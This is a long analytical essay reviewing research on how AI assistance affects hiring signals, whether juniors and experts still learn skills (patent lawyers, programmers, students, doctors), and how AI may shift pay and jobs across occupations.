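People have good reason to conceal their use of AI. In the experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers relied on AI less when evaluators could see how much they relied on it, and did worse as a result. Evaluators did penalize reliance on AI, marking people down slightly more for accepting three extra AI recommendations than for giving one wrong answer.

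Hiding AI use can backfire, though. One small-business owner told the interviewer that the firm's graphic designer seemed to be pasting instructions into an AI tool, and that the owner "really ought to just skip the middleman". Nobody had told the designer this, so the designer had no chance to show what else they could do.

Juniors can misjudge themselves too. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes experiments by Fernandes and colleagues in which people solved logic problems like those in the American law-school entrance test. In the first, with 246 people, those using AI scored about 3 points above the baseline but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points. The weakest performers normally overestimate themselves most, but with AI that pattern flattened or disappeared.

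Koch calls this gap between what people produce and what they understand output-competence decoupling. Fluent explanations may widen it. In another experiment Koch cites, with 301 people, longer AI explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. A junior who judges their own ability by the quality of the draft can overestimate it, just as a manager can.

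In the essay *Appearing Productive in The Workplace*, an engineer describes an extreme case, in which a colleague from outside engineering spent two months building a data system with AI and couldn't explain how any of it worked. The engineer says anyone with two years in the field would have seen that the design was wrong, but the managers liked the apparent progress. This is one person's account, so it can't show how common such cases are.

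### What can replace polish

The simplest replacement inside a firm is conversation. The senior lawyer can ask the junior why the contract gives thirty days' notice and what would happen if the mill used it. This takes ten minutes, and understanding is hard to fake in person. Van Nuenen and colleagues recommend that employers specify which parts of the work a person must do and be able to account for, because a general rule to disclose AI use doesn't reveal the effort and understanding behind the work.

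*Performance Manipulation* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026) separates routine effort, which AI makes far more productive, from creative effort, which is more productive for people with expertise. In its model, once AI is strong enough, everyone relies on routine effort, and a good result no longer shows expertise. Spence's condition then fails for tests of job applicants, as it does for letters. Take-home assignments are the most vulnerable, and many technology and law firms have replaced them with live, supervised tests. Google is trying out interviews in which candidates repair faulty code with an AI assistant, and interviewers judge how well they direct it and check its answers.

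To test their model, Qiu and colleagues analysed nearly 1,500 programs from machine-learning competitions on the site Kaggle. Stronger competitors used about 50% more creative techniques than weaker competitors, but no greater number of routine ones. However, the competitions took place before ChatGPT, so the results show only that ability was visible when AI was weak. The model also assumes that AI doesn't help with creative effort, which is less safe now that AI models often produce original solutions. If AI supplies the judgment as well, even a well-designed test may reveal little about the candidate.

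Live tests also take more of the employer's time than letters, which take a minute each to read. Some vacancies attract 250 or more candidates, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *AI Is Killing the Cover Letter*. Suppose 25 of 250 candidates are able and the firm has time to test 20. If it picks the 20 at random, it will meet two able people on average. If letters helped it pick a shortlist in which half were able, it would meet ten.

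Firms will look for another way to choose whom to test, and the obvious ones are track records and referrals. Both favour people who already have a career. When employers stop trusting cover letters, a freelancer with a hundred good ratings gains, and so does a lawyer whose former boss will recommend them. Even an able newcomer has neither ratings nor referrals. On Freelancer.com, workers whom nobody on the site had yet hired sent 12.5% of applications before ChatGPT and 20.7% after, so the share from those who most needed a way to stand out grew as letters lost value. *Signaling in the Age of AI* warns that this loss could do more harm in markets with fewer credible alternatives. The same applies to people who have no alternatives, including graduates looking for a first job.

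Galdin and Silbert suggest that employers could hire more people for short trials and learn from their work. Suppose a trial costs $200 and one newcomer in four is able. The employer spends $800 on average to find an able worker, which is worthwhile only if that worker brings in more than $800. Once the worker has a good rating, other employers can hire them without paying for a trial, so each employer has a reason to wait for another to pay for the trials.

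## Whether people still learn the work

An employer who finds an able worker through a live test or a paid trial benefits from training that happened somewhere else. AI could affect whether junior lawyers learn to write contracts while a model drafts them, whether senior lawyers get worse at it after a few years of relying on AI, and whether firms have anyone to take over when the seniors retire. These outcomes can differ. Juniors might learn quickly with AI but find that few firms hire them, or seniors might keep their skills while no juniors are learning the work.

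Most of the evidence concerns novices, and studies usually measure their learning by how well they do the task without AI. The results already described are mixed. Support workers who had used their tool for months stayed faster during outages, and Argentine participants did no worse than others on a test minutes after losing the assistant. But consultants who had used ChatGPT for data science answered technical questions no better than those who hadn't.

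### Three months with patent lawyers

A patent application describes an invention and contains claims, the sentences that define what the patent protects. Words such as "must" or "essential" can needlessly narrow that protection, and patent lawyers call them "patent profanity". Lawyers learn to avoid them over years of supervised practice.

In *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (2026), Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues studied 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms. They randomly gave 90 of them InFlow, an unreleased Google writing tool, for three months and left the other 43 with their usual legal software. InFlow could rewrite a sentence, add text, comment on a draft as an editor or a patent expert might, and look for inconsistencies. The experiment ran from May 2025 to February 2026, and during that time Google switched InFlow's chat feature to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model.

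The lawyers did three test tasks. Park's (2026) Korean summary, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*, lists how many people finished each one.

| Task | Who could use AI | Finished without InFlow (of 43) | Finished with InFlow (of 90) | Effect of having InFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, day 10 | InFlow group | 35 | 70 | 0.34 SD better |
| Harder draft, day 90 | InFlow group | 31 | 67 | 0.38 SD better |
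| Review of a faulty draft, day 90 | Nobody | 29 | 62 | Seniors 0.45 SD better, juniors no better on average |

For the drafts, the lawyers received an imaginary inventor's notes and drawings and wrote part of a patent application. Six lawyers at a separate firm marked the work, two to each piece, without knowing who had used AI. They judged, for example, whether the patent would hold up in court and whether its claims were as broad as the rules allow. Junior lawyers, those with less than seven years' experience, gained more from AI on the drafts than senior lawyers did, which narrowed the gap between them, as other studies had found.

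The review tested the lawyers' judgment without AI. Each lawyer received a fictional patent draft, written by AI and full of errors of substance and style. They corrected its title, field, background, summary and claims, and added five to ten comments on its strengths and weaknesses. Senior lawyers who had used InFlow for three months did better than seniors who hadn't. Juniors who had used it did no better on average than those who hadn't, but more of them scored high and more scored low, according to Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* Autor and colleagues suggest that AI helped some juniors learn faster but replaced learning for others.

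In *The economist behind the 'China shock' tackles Gen Z's AI paradox*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Autor called AI "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer" and warned young professionals of an "illusion of competence". In this experiment, a junior would be under that illusion if they took better drafts as proof of better judgment.

Autor's explanation is that seniors already had the mental models they needed to learn from the tool. A senior can tell why a suggested claim is better or worse than their own and learns from each suggestion, while a junior who can't tell just accepts or rejects it.

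### How far to trust the patent result

Only 91 of the 133 lawyers finished everything. The InFlow group lost 28 people and the other group 14, about a third of each. Different kinds of people may have left each group, though the similar dropout rates are reassuring. If the weakest tenth of the InFlow group quit because they dreaded the test without AI, and the others left for unrelated reasons, the group's average would rise by about 0.2 SD without anyone having learned anything. If instead the best InFlow users were too busy to continue, the study would understate what people learned.

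Dread was probably not the main reason. Of the 67 InFlow users who finished the last draft, only five skipped the review, compared with two of the 31 others.

A bigger problem is that only 24 juniors completed the review, and just seven of them had worked without InFlow. If scores vary as much among juniors as among the lawyers overall, chance alone could easily move the difference between such small groups by 0.45 SD. Even if InFlow had taught juniors as much as seniors, the estimated gain for juniors would be zero or negative about one time in six. The wider spread of juniors' scores is also uncertain, since seven people are too few to show reliably how much juniors normally vary. The seniors' result is firmer because it rests on 67 people, but a rough calculation from the group sizes alone still gives a plausible range from about zero to almost 1 SD. An analysis that allows for differences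 between firms could narrow that range.

The original plan, registered in Autor (2025), *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, would have avoided some of these doubts by having up to 350 lawyers review sample drafts at the beginning as well as at the end. In the actual experiment, the lawyers reviewed a draft only at the end, so it shows how the groups compared after three months but not how much any lawyer had improved.

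The test may also have favoured the InFlow users, because they had spent three months reading AI-written patent text and the draft they reviewed was AI-written too. Some of what the seniors learned may have been how to spot the mistakes AI tends to make, a useful skill in 2026 but a narrower one than judging patents.

Google supplied the tool, paid for the experiment and employed six of the seven people who wrote the paper. The firms also draft patents for Google. Blind marking makes it hard for these ties to bias the scores, and the finding that juniors didn't learn on average does little to promote the tool.

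### What people learn in an hour or less

Two shorter experiments suggest that how a person uses AI matters more than whether they have it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library for asynchronous programs, which start one job while waiting for another to finish, and randomly gave some of them an AI assistant. All the developers then took a test on the library's concepts and on reading and debugging code. Those who had used AI scored 17% lower and had not been significantly faster, according to *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026).

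Shen and Tamkin identified six ways of using the assistant, three of which preserved learning. Developers who asked it to explain concepts, or who adapted its suggestions by hand, still learned the library. Those who let it write or debug the code scored far lower, and debugging is the skill people need most when they supervise an AI that writes code. Developers who delegated everything saved some time, so people with deadlines have a reason to choose the approach that teaches least.

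However, the developers chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more able to begin with, and might have learned more with any tool.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran larger experiments on simpler skills. In the first, 354 Americans worked on 12 fraction problems, such as 5/6 − 1/3. Some had a GPT-5 assistant that already had the solutions, so they could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The AI group solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%.

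The size of that gap is misleading. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could solve that many without knowing any fractions. This removed 43 of the 163 people working alone and only six of the 191 with AI, so more weak participants stayed in the AI group. The researchers noticed this and repeated the experiment with 667 people, using a short test that everyone took without help to decide whom to exclude. The gap in correct answers fell from 17 percentage points to 6 (71% for people who had used AI, 77% for the others), and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, people who had used AI answered 76% of the questions correctly without it, compared with 89% for the others, and skipped more.

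In the second fractions experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had worked alone. Those who had ignored the assistant solved 89%. They can't have learned from an assistant they didn't use, so they were probably more able or more motivated than the rest, even though the three groups had done about equally well on the first test. Ability or motivation may also partly explain the score of those who asked for hints.

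Liu and colleagues think instant answers change how long people expect a problem to take, so working alone feels harder than before. A simpler explanation is that the people without AI had just done about a dozen fraction problems by hand, while those who asked the AI for answers hadn't. Participants also earned the same $2.60 to $3.40 whether their answers were right or wrong, and the final problems came immediately after they lost access to the AI. So the experiments show how a quarter of an hour of copying affects the next few minutes of work on a low-stakes task, but not whether the effect lasts or grows.

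Aouad and colleagues model what might happen over a longer period. In the simplest version, the quality of a draft is the sum of a person's skill, the AI's help and the person's effort, and people stop working when the draft is good enough. If good enough means 10, a junior with a skill of 3 puts in 7 units of effort without AI, and 2 with an AI that supplies 5. The drafts are equally good, but the junior gets less than a third of the practice, and in the model skill grows only through effort. With enough help from AI, people's skill can fall so far that they eventually produce less than they would with a weaker tool. When the AI is unreliable and some people are better at judging its output, people in the model can also split into two groups, one whose skill keeps growing and one whose skill doesn't. This resembles the split among the junior patent lawyers, but the model only shows that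 such a split is possible.

The first good evidence on these questions came from an experiment in high-school mathematics that Bastani and colleagues published in 2025, using tools based on GPT-4. According to *When the Scaffold Stays On*, students with an ordinary chat assistant got 48% better marks when practising, but 17% worse marks in an exam without AI. Students whose assistant gave hints instead of answers also did better in practice, and their exam marks did not suffer. Because the researchers decided which assistant each student got, this is stronger evidence that hints protect learning than studies of people who chose to ask for hints. But the hints only prevented a drop in exam marks, and GPT-4 is an old model that made more mistakes than current ones.

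### Programmers who practise for years

Studies lasting minutes or months can't show what happens over a career. The same study, by Song Yao of Washington University in St. Louis, follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. It links some of them to two prestigious contests, the International Olympiad in Informatics for school pupils and the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) for university teams. Codeforces can't stop people from using AI, but both contests ban it and supervise finalists in person.

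Yao couldn't see who used AI, so he looked for signs of it in people's practice records. Someone who pastes in AI-written code tends to solve more problems at the first attempt, make fewer attempts overall and spend less time on quick fixes. Users who joined in later years showed more of this pattern.

Among users with no link to the two contests, a pattern one standard deviation stronger was associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller after ChatGPT's release, or 6% below the average gain. Among those who had reached a contest, the pattern had no clear link to rating gains. Among ICPC competitors who had started in the AI era, those who shifted more towards the pattern before the contest were on teams that scored somewhat higher, although a result this strong would occur about one time in eighteen if there were no real link.

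Yao suggests that some people use AI to replace practice while others use it to practise better. An open website has both kinds of user, but only people who have learned something get through the qualifying rounds, which also ban AI. This would explain why the same habits are associated with slower progress on the website and better results among those who qualify.

The pattern could have other causes, though. Good programmers also solve more problems at the first attempt, and people can copy solutions from other people. The shift in practice habits didn't clearly start with either GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT. Codeforces ratings are a doubtful measure of skill if some competitors also use AI in the rated contests. ICPC scores are for teams, while Yao examined individuals' records. The study is better evidence that a supervised test can distinguish between people with similar practice records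 than it is of how much AI helps or harms learning.

### Experts who come to rely on AI

The best-known evidence that experts can lose skills they already have comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. Software can now mark suspicious areas on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced such software. They compared examinations done without it in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

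Before doctors began using the software, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found one in 22.4%, or about 60 fewer patients in every 1,000. The researchers suggest that doctors had come to depend on the software to direct their attention.

Liu and colleagues count the study among the largely correlational evidence for loss of skill. It had no random assignment and no comparison group that never got the software, so anything else that changed between the two periods could have lowered the detection rate. The centres did about 1,380 colonoscopies in the later period, up from about 800, and busier doctors may look less carefully. Even when doctors used the software in that period, they found adenomas in only about 25% of patients, fewer than they had found without it a few months earlier. Unless the software itself made doctors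 worse, this suggests that something besides dependence on it lowered the rate.

The software was also a narrow image-recognition tool, not generative AI, but people can hand over many more decisions to general-purpose AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* also mentions an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters who had a high-quality AI tool paid less attention, deferred to the tool and stopped improving.

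The senior patent lawyers improved while using AI, which seems to contradict these findings. A possible reason is that InFlow's users still did the writing and deciding, while the colonoscopy software did some of the noticing for the doctors. Three months may also be too short for a lawyer with ten years' experience to lose any skill, although the doctors in Poland apparently did in that time. It seems that experts can lose a skill they stop using, but nobody has measured well how often AI causes this, how fast it happens or how quickly the skill comes back.

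### Where the next seniors come from

Even if AI harms no one who uses it, a profession could run out of experts, because juniors learn by doing routine work that firms may give to AI instead. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* argues that lawyers, radiologists and economists acquired their judgment by working through cases unaided, making instructive mistakes and being corrected, rather than by being told the answer.

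Law firms used to get this training almost free. Suppose a senior's time costs $400 an hour and a junior's $100. Writing the timber contract by hand takes the senior five hours, or $2,000. The junior needs ten hours, and the senior then checks the draft for an hour and a half, for a total of $1,600. The firm saves $400 by giving the contract to the junior, who also learns from writing it.

With AI, the senior can draft a contract in 20 minutes and check it in an hour and a half, for about $730. A contract that the junior writes by hand still costs $1,600, so the practice now costs the firm $870 per contract, or $87,000 if a junior needs a hundred contracts to become good. The junior could also use AI, for about $630 including the check, but would then get 20 minutes of practice per contract instead of ten hours.

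A firm might still pay $87,000 for a good senior lawyer. But, as with paid trials for newcomers, a rival can hire the lawyer afterwards, so each firm would prefer that others pay for the training. If most firms reason this way, all of them will eventually have trouble finding senior staff, including firms that need more people to check AI's work. Issues in Science and Technology's *The AI Expertise Paradox* makes this case in reply to Autor's argument that high-level judgment will stay valuable. The people who will have that judgment in twenty years need to do routine work now. Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession's *From up or out to up and out* also warns that AI threatens the training of law-firm associates.

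Technology other than generative AI has also made it harder for people to learn their work. *When the Scaffold Stays On* cites Beane's research on surgical robots, which let the expert surgeon at the console do almost everything. Trainees took less part in operations, the approved ways of learning surgery stopped working, and some trainees found other ways to practise.

Juniors who do get jobs may also learn less from their seniors. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) is based on interviews with junior software developers. In 12 of its 13 reports, juniors no longer ask senior colleagues how to write something or which library to use, because AI answers those questions. They still ask about project conventions, business rules and system design. This saves seniors time, and the questions juniors still ask are probably the ones that pass on tacit knowledge. But most of the developers felt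 that they learned less deeply with AI, and one said that "sometimes it feels like, without AI, you wouldn't be doing so well". Thirteen reports are too few to show how common this is, and people are poor judges of how much they have learned.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found a 16% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, but that fall doesn't show whether those who still have jobs are learning the work.

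### Can tutoring replace the routine work?

People may be able to learn judgment without doing the work that firms used to pay for, contrary to the apprenticeship argument. Much of that work was repetitive, and a junior who has drafted the same confidentiality agreement 50 times probably learned most of what they could from it in the first ten. AI could let juniors practise on harder cases, with explanations whenever they want them.

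Chess offers some support. Players can practise against a computer at any hour but can't use one in contests. *When the Scaffold Stays On* cites a study by Gaessler and Piezunka in which training with chess computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year, mostly among lower-rated players. But the computer replaced an opponent, so players still had to find their own moves, whereas a junior who asks an AI model for a contract doesn't have to work out how to draft it.

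AI models know enough to teach some subjects. *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds* (Toohey, 2026) reports a study in which 16 law professors answered 40 questions about contract law and then compared answers without knowing who had written them. They preferred the AI's answer in 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons. The study measured how good the answers were, not how much students learn from them, and in the school mathematics experiment good answers got in the way of learning.

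AI can also help human teachers. The Slow Panic's blog post *The Apprenticeship Cliff* describes a randomised experiment with Tutor CoPilot, which suggests next steps to human tutors, such as asking a guiding question. Students whose tutors used it were more likely to master the topic. A law firm could use a similar tool to help a senior lawyer who knows the work well but explains it badly.

A firm could also use its old contracts for practice. The senior gives the junior an early draft from a finished deal, asks for its flaws, and compares the answer with what the firm changed and what went wrong later. If each case takes an hour of the junior's time, a hundred cost $10,000 instead of $87,000, though the firm earns nothing from them. The junior might learn that a short notice period ruined a client, which could otherwise take years to find out. But nobody has shown that finding flaws in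 old drafts teaches as much as writing new ones, and old drafts give no practice with clients who forget to mention something important.

The hardest part may be getting people to practise. In the second fractions experiment, most people with an AI assistant mainly asked it for answers, although they could have asked for hints. Supervised tests without AI give people a reason to learn. *When the Scaffold Stays On* mentions a similar suggestion from an MIT committee on teaching, to let students use AI freely on assignments in courses whose main exam forbids it. Law firms could adopt the same rule and base promotions partly on how well people review a draft without AI.

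### What evidence would decide it

Which skills are worth testing without AI depends on which ones people will still need. If AI is always available and always does a task correctly, forgetting how to do that task does little harm. Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents* reports that current and former Google and Meta lawyers say experienced attorneys often prefer AI-drafted patents in blind tests, so drafting by hand may matter less in a few years. Checking will matter as long as a person is responsible for the result. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, points out that under 2024 US patent-office guidance, lawyers who use AI still have to check the accuracy of what they file.

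The most useful test would therefore give people realistic AI work that contains errors and count how many of the errors they catch, much as the patent review did. To find out whether novices learn, a trial should test them on problems they haven't seen at the start, after a year, and again some weeks after they stop using AI. It should compare people using an ordinary assistant, people using one that gives hints first, and people without AI. It should also try to test people who drop out. Each group would need about 175 people for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 SD between two groups. The patent experiment ended with 17 juniors who had used AI and seven who hadn't.

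To test whether experts lose skill, hospitals could switch the AI off on randomly chosen days for several years and compare doctors' results on those days with their own earlier results and with those of doctors who never used it. Some doctors should then stop using it, to show whether any lost skill returns. The days without AI are justified only if patients benefit enough from what hospitals learn, and they become harder to defend as the software improves.

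The question of whether a profession still produces experts will take the longest to answer. The best measure would compare how long it takes before recruits' work no longer needs checking, in firms that gave routine tasks to AI and in similar firms that didn't. It would have to include people who never got hired. Otherwise, a profession that trained only a few recruits, but trained them very well, would seem to be producing experts normally. A patent lawyer who started work when ChatGPT came out will not reach the seven-year mark that Autor and colleagues used for seniors until late 2029.

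## Pay, jobs and the value of scarce knowledge

Few people will spend seven years becoming a senior patent lawyer unless the knowledge pays well. AI can make lawyers much more productive without raising their pay, because clients pay most for scarce skills and AI can make a skill common.

### Why a more productive worker may earn less

Suppose 100 lawyers each write 10 supply contracts a month at $1,000 apiece, so each earns $10,000 a month. AI then doubles their output. To sell 2,000 contracts instead of 1,000, the lawyers have to cut their prices, and how far depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers respond to price. With an elasticity of 2, a 1% price cut sells about 2% more contracts. The price falls to $707 and each lawyer earns about $14,100. With an elasticity of 0.5, the price falls to $250 and each lawyer earns $5,000.

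Now suppose AI also lets 50 other people write contracts just as well. The 150 of them produce 3,000 contracts a month. Each earns about $11,500 if the elasticity is 2 and about $2,200 if it is 0.5. In general, for small changes,

growth in pay = (1 − 1/e) × growth in output per worker − (1/e) × growth in the number of workers

where e is the elasticity. The original lawyers always lose something when newcomers arrive. The newcomers gain if they earned less before, which makes the same change good news for a paralegal and bad news for a lawyer. Freelance sites, where clients shifted towards cheaper workers, may be an early example.

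### Clerks, taxi drivers and expert tasks

In *Expertise*, David Autor and Neil Thompson, an MIT researcher who studies technology and work, propose a theory of when newcomers enter an occupation. They start with two office jobs in which computers took over much of the routine work, with opposite results. Accounting clerks recorded transactions and reconciled bank statements, while inventory clerks checked stock and computed prices.

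| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Workers in 1980 | 1.62 million | 0.54 million |
| Workers in 2018 | 1.11 million | 1.48 million |
| Hourly pay in 1980 | $13.07 | $14.30 |
| Hourly pay in 2018 | $18.17 | $12.43 |

The pay figures are adjusted for inflation. Average pay across all occupations rose by roughly a quarter over the same years, so accounting clerks' pay rose only about a tenth relative to the average, while inventory clerks' pay fell by about 30% relative to it.

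In the theory, each job is a bundle of tasks, and a worker must be able to do every task that a machine doesn't. Software took over accounting clerks' filing and arithmetic, leaving the problem-solving, which fewer people could do. It also took over inventory clerks' tracking and price calculations, leaving counting and stocking, which almost anyone could do. Automating a job's hardest tasks means more people qualify, so employment rises and pay falls. Automating its simplest tasks means fewer people qualify, so employment falls and pay rises.

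The case of accounting clerks also fits another explanation. If firms need only so much bookkeeping, they would need fewer clerks when each one works faster, even if just as many people were qualified. Autor and Thompson acknowledge this possibility, but their model rules it out by assuming that demand is elastic.

Thompson's other example, in MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*, is taxi driving. Drivers once needed to know the local streets in detail. Satellite navigation replaced that knowledge, and many more people now work as drivers, for lower pay. But ride-hailing apps spread in the same period and also made it easier to work as a driver, so navigation was probably only part of the cause.

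Automation can also lower the expertise a job requires and later raise it. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson describe how Amazon's inventory software removed most of the thinking from warehouse work. Amazon's robots are now taking over the simple work that remained, so the jobs left may become fewer, more technical and better paid.

### How strong the evidence from 303 occupations is

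To test the theory on 303 American occupations, Autor and Thompson measured expertise by the wording of official job descriptions, so that the measure would not depend on pay or degrees. If a task's description contains words that are rare in everyday English and typical of one field, such as engineering or plumbing, the task probably needs specialist knowledge. The method works badly for executives, whose official tasks include vague ones such as "prepare plans".

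They then compared each occupation's tasks in 1977 with its tasks in 2018, using software that matches descriptions by meaning. File clerks, for example, had stopped punching data onto cards and started entering it into computers. Finally, they compared these changes with pay and employment between 1980 and 2018.

A rise of one standard deviation in the expertise an occupation required went with 18% higher pay (plausible range about 9% to 31%). A rise of a tenth of a standard deviation went with about 5% lower employment (1% to 9%). Apart from changes in expertise, occupations whose list of tasks grew by 10% had about 3% higher pay and 14% higher employment.

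However, few occupations changed by anywhere near one SD. The average rise in expertise over the whole period was about 0.03 SD, which corresponds to about 0.5% more pay. Even in clerical work, where expertise rose most, the average rise was about 0.12 SD, or 2% more pay. Some occupations changed much more. The theory seems to predict the direction of the effect on pay correctly, but changes in expertise alone explain less than 4% of the differences in pay growth between occupations.

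Some other factor might also have changed both the tasks and the pay. To reduce this problem, Autor and Thompson calculated how much expertise each occupation would have required if its only change had been to lose all its routine tasks, the ones computers were best at. Pay moved as this calculation predicted. The result for employment was clear only after they left out four occupations that had shrunk dramatically, including telephone operators. They call their evidence illustrative, which seems fair.

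### Which tasks generative AI takes

The theory gives different forecasts for people with the same job title. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson expect AI to take over routine debugging and standard code from senior software engineers, leaving them with design and harder problems, so their pay should rise. They expect beginners' pay to fall, because writing working code was the most expert thing junior engineers did. They think more people may do this work, as those who know what they want to build but can't program move in.

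Lawyers are in a similar position. When AI takes over drafting, senior lawyers lose some of their work but still make the judgments about such things as a notice period, while junior lawyers lose most of the work they were hired to do.

Diagnosis is an expert task for doctors. If AI can diagnose, nurse practitioners could do more of it, and doctors' pay could fall while patients in rural areas get better care. But if the law lets only doctors act on the AI's diagnosis, they become more productive without facing new competitors, and their pay could rise instead.

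King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026) describes research by Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey on hundreds of millions of job postings in 39 countries, before and after ChatGPT's release. Postings fell by an average of 6.1% in occupations where AI could automate many tasks. Pay rose where AI took over the simpler tasks, such as paperwork for human resources specialists, and fell where it took over the specialised ones, as it did for junior software engineers.

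Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026) describe the same result more cautiously in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*. They report that advertised pay rose where AI raised the expertise a job required and did not rise where AI lowered it. The theory therefore looks better supported for jobs where AI raises the required expertise than for jobs where AI lowers it.

If the theory is right, it matters which group is larger. PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) puts 22% of advertised jobs in the group where AI does the basic work, and reports that these jobs are thriving. It puts 52% in the group where AI takes on the complex work, and reports that these are falling behind. PwC is a consultancy that advises companies on AI, and these shares depend heavily on how each task is classified.

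Hosseini and Lichtinger weigh the arrival of newcomers against the gain in productivity, much as in the formula above. They had language models rate how much expertise each of 19,265 tasks in 923 occupations needs with and without AI, and calculated the time AI saves. They then put these estimates into a model of the whole labour market.

In the model, people in upper-middle jobs become more productive but face many new competitors. People at the very top gain most, because few others are close enough to their level to compete even with AI's help. Low-paid workers gain a little, because some of their colleagues move up into better jobs, leaving fewer people to do the work. Inequality between occupations rises, because newcomers offset only part of the effect of higher productivity at the top.

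Newcomers also arrive slowly. In a version of the model where people need time to retrain, easier entry eventually reduces inequality between occupations by about 9%, but it takes nine years for 80% of this effect to appear. The weak point is the language model's ratings of how much easier AI makes a task, which are hard to check, as Hosseini and Lichtinger acknowledge.

### Experts who handle the exceptions

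*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) presents another theory, about how people divide work inside a firm. In its model, each person has a level of knowledge between 0 and 1, the share of problems they can solve alone. Less knowledgeable people do the routine work and pass the problems they can't solve to more knowledgeable people. This shields experts from routine work, as in a law firm where juniors draft and seniors deal with the difficult clauses.

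AI agents in the model have a fixed level of knowledge. If they are autonomous, they can do the routine work and pass the problems they can't solve to an expert. If the agents can solve 42.5% of problems, and each request takes an expert half as long as a whole task, each agent uses 0.5 × 0.575, or about 0.29, of an expert's time, so one expert can supervise about 3.5 agents. An expert who can solve everything adds 0.575 to each agent's output, and earns 3.5 × 0.575, or about 2. If better agents solve 85% of problems, the expert adds only 0.15 to each but can supervise 13.3 of them, and again earns 2.

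The table gives pay when people's knowledge is spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in Ide and Talamàs's illustrations. A pay of 1 equals what a person who can solve every problem would produce alone.

| Person's knowledge | Pay without AI | Pay with AI at 0.425 | Pay with AI at 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| 0.425 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.48 | 0.85 |
| 0.9 | 1.14 | 1.65 | 1.03 |
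| 1 | 1.58 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

With the weaker AI, experts do very well. The least knowledgeable people lose, because they compete with AI for routine work and the best experts now help AI agents instead of them. With the stronger AI, the least knowledgeable gain because AI can help them, but a specialist who can solve 90% of problems earns less than before AI existed. Among people who know more than the AI, only those in about the top 5% of the population gain. People whose knowledge exactly matches the AI's always lose. If AI could solve everything, even the best expert would earn 1, down from 1.58.

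In Autor and Thompson's theory, a specialist's pay depends on which tasks AI takes. In Ide and Talamàs's, it depends on how far the specialist's knowledge exceeds the AI's. Both predict that the senior lawyer will do well while AI drafts well but overlooks the notice period, and do worse once AI catches such points itself. They disagree more about juniors. Autor and Thompson expect more people to enter the work at lower pay. Ide and Talamàs expect basic AI to take the routine work, which moves the better juniors into solving problems sooner and leaves the weakest worse off. PwC reports that the junior jobs most exposed to AI are seven times as likely as the least exposed to require traditionally senior skills such as leadership, which fits Ide and Talamàs better.

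But their model leaves out most of the checking. An AI agent in the model recognises when it is stuck and asks for help, whereas the draft contract reads smoothly whether or not the notice period is right. If the expert also has to spend a tenth of a task's time reading each piece of work, then with AI at 0.85 the expert can supervise 5.7 agents instead of 13.3, and earns 0.86 from supervising them instead of 2, which is less than from working alone. With AI at 0.425, the same reading lowers the expert's pay only from 2 to about 1.5. Experts would therefore gain much less than the model predicts where somebody has to read all the work, especially once AI makes few mistakes.

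The model is also one way to reconcile the studies of levelling with what has happened to jobs. AI that only gives advice can't compete with novices for work, and in the model it benefits the least knowledgeable most. The experiments on customer support, writing and consulting tested AI in this role, but employers may see it more as a basic co-worker. Ide and Talamàs cite Berger and colleagues' study of job adverts, in which postings for entry-level office work fell after ChatGPT's release while postings for executives rose.

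### Fewer openings for young workers

The best-known evidence on jobs comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In the August 2026 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson and colleagues follow millions of workers up to June 2026 and find no widespread job losses across the economy. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less-exposed occupations. Experienced workers have no comparable gap.

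The 19% is the gap in employment between the two groups, not the share of these young people who lost their jobs. If each group starts with 100 workers, the gap is 19% when the exposed group shrinks to 89 and the less-exposed group grows to 110. It is also 19% when the exposed group stays at 100 and the other grows to 123.

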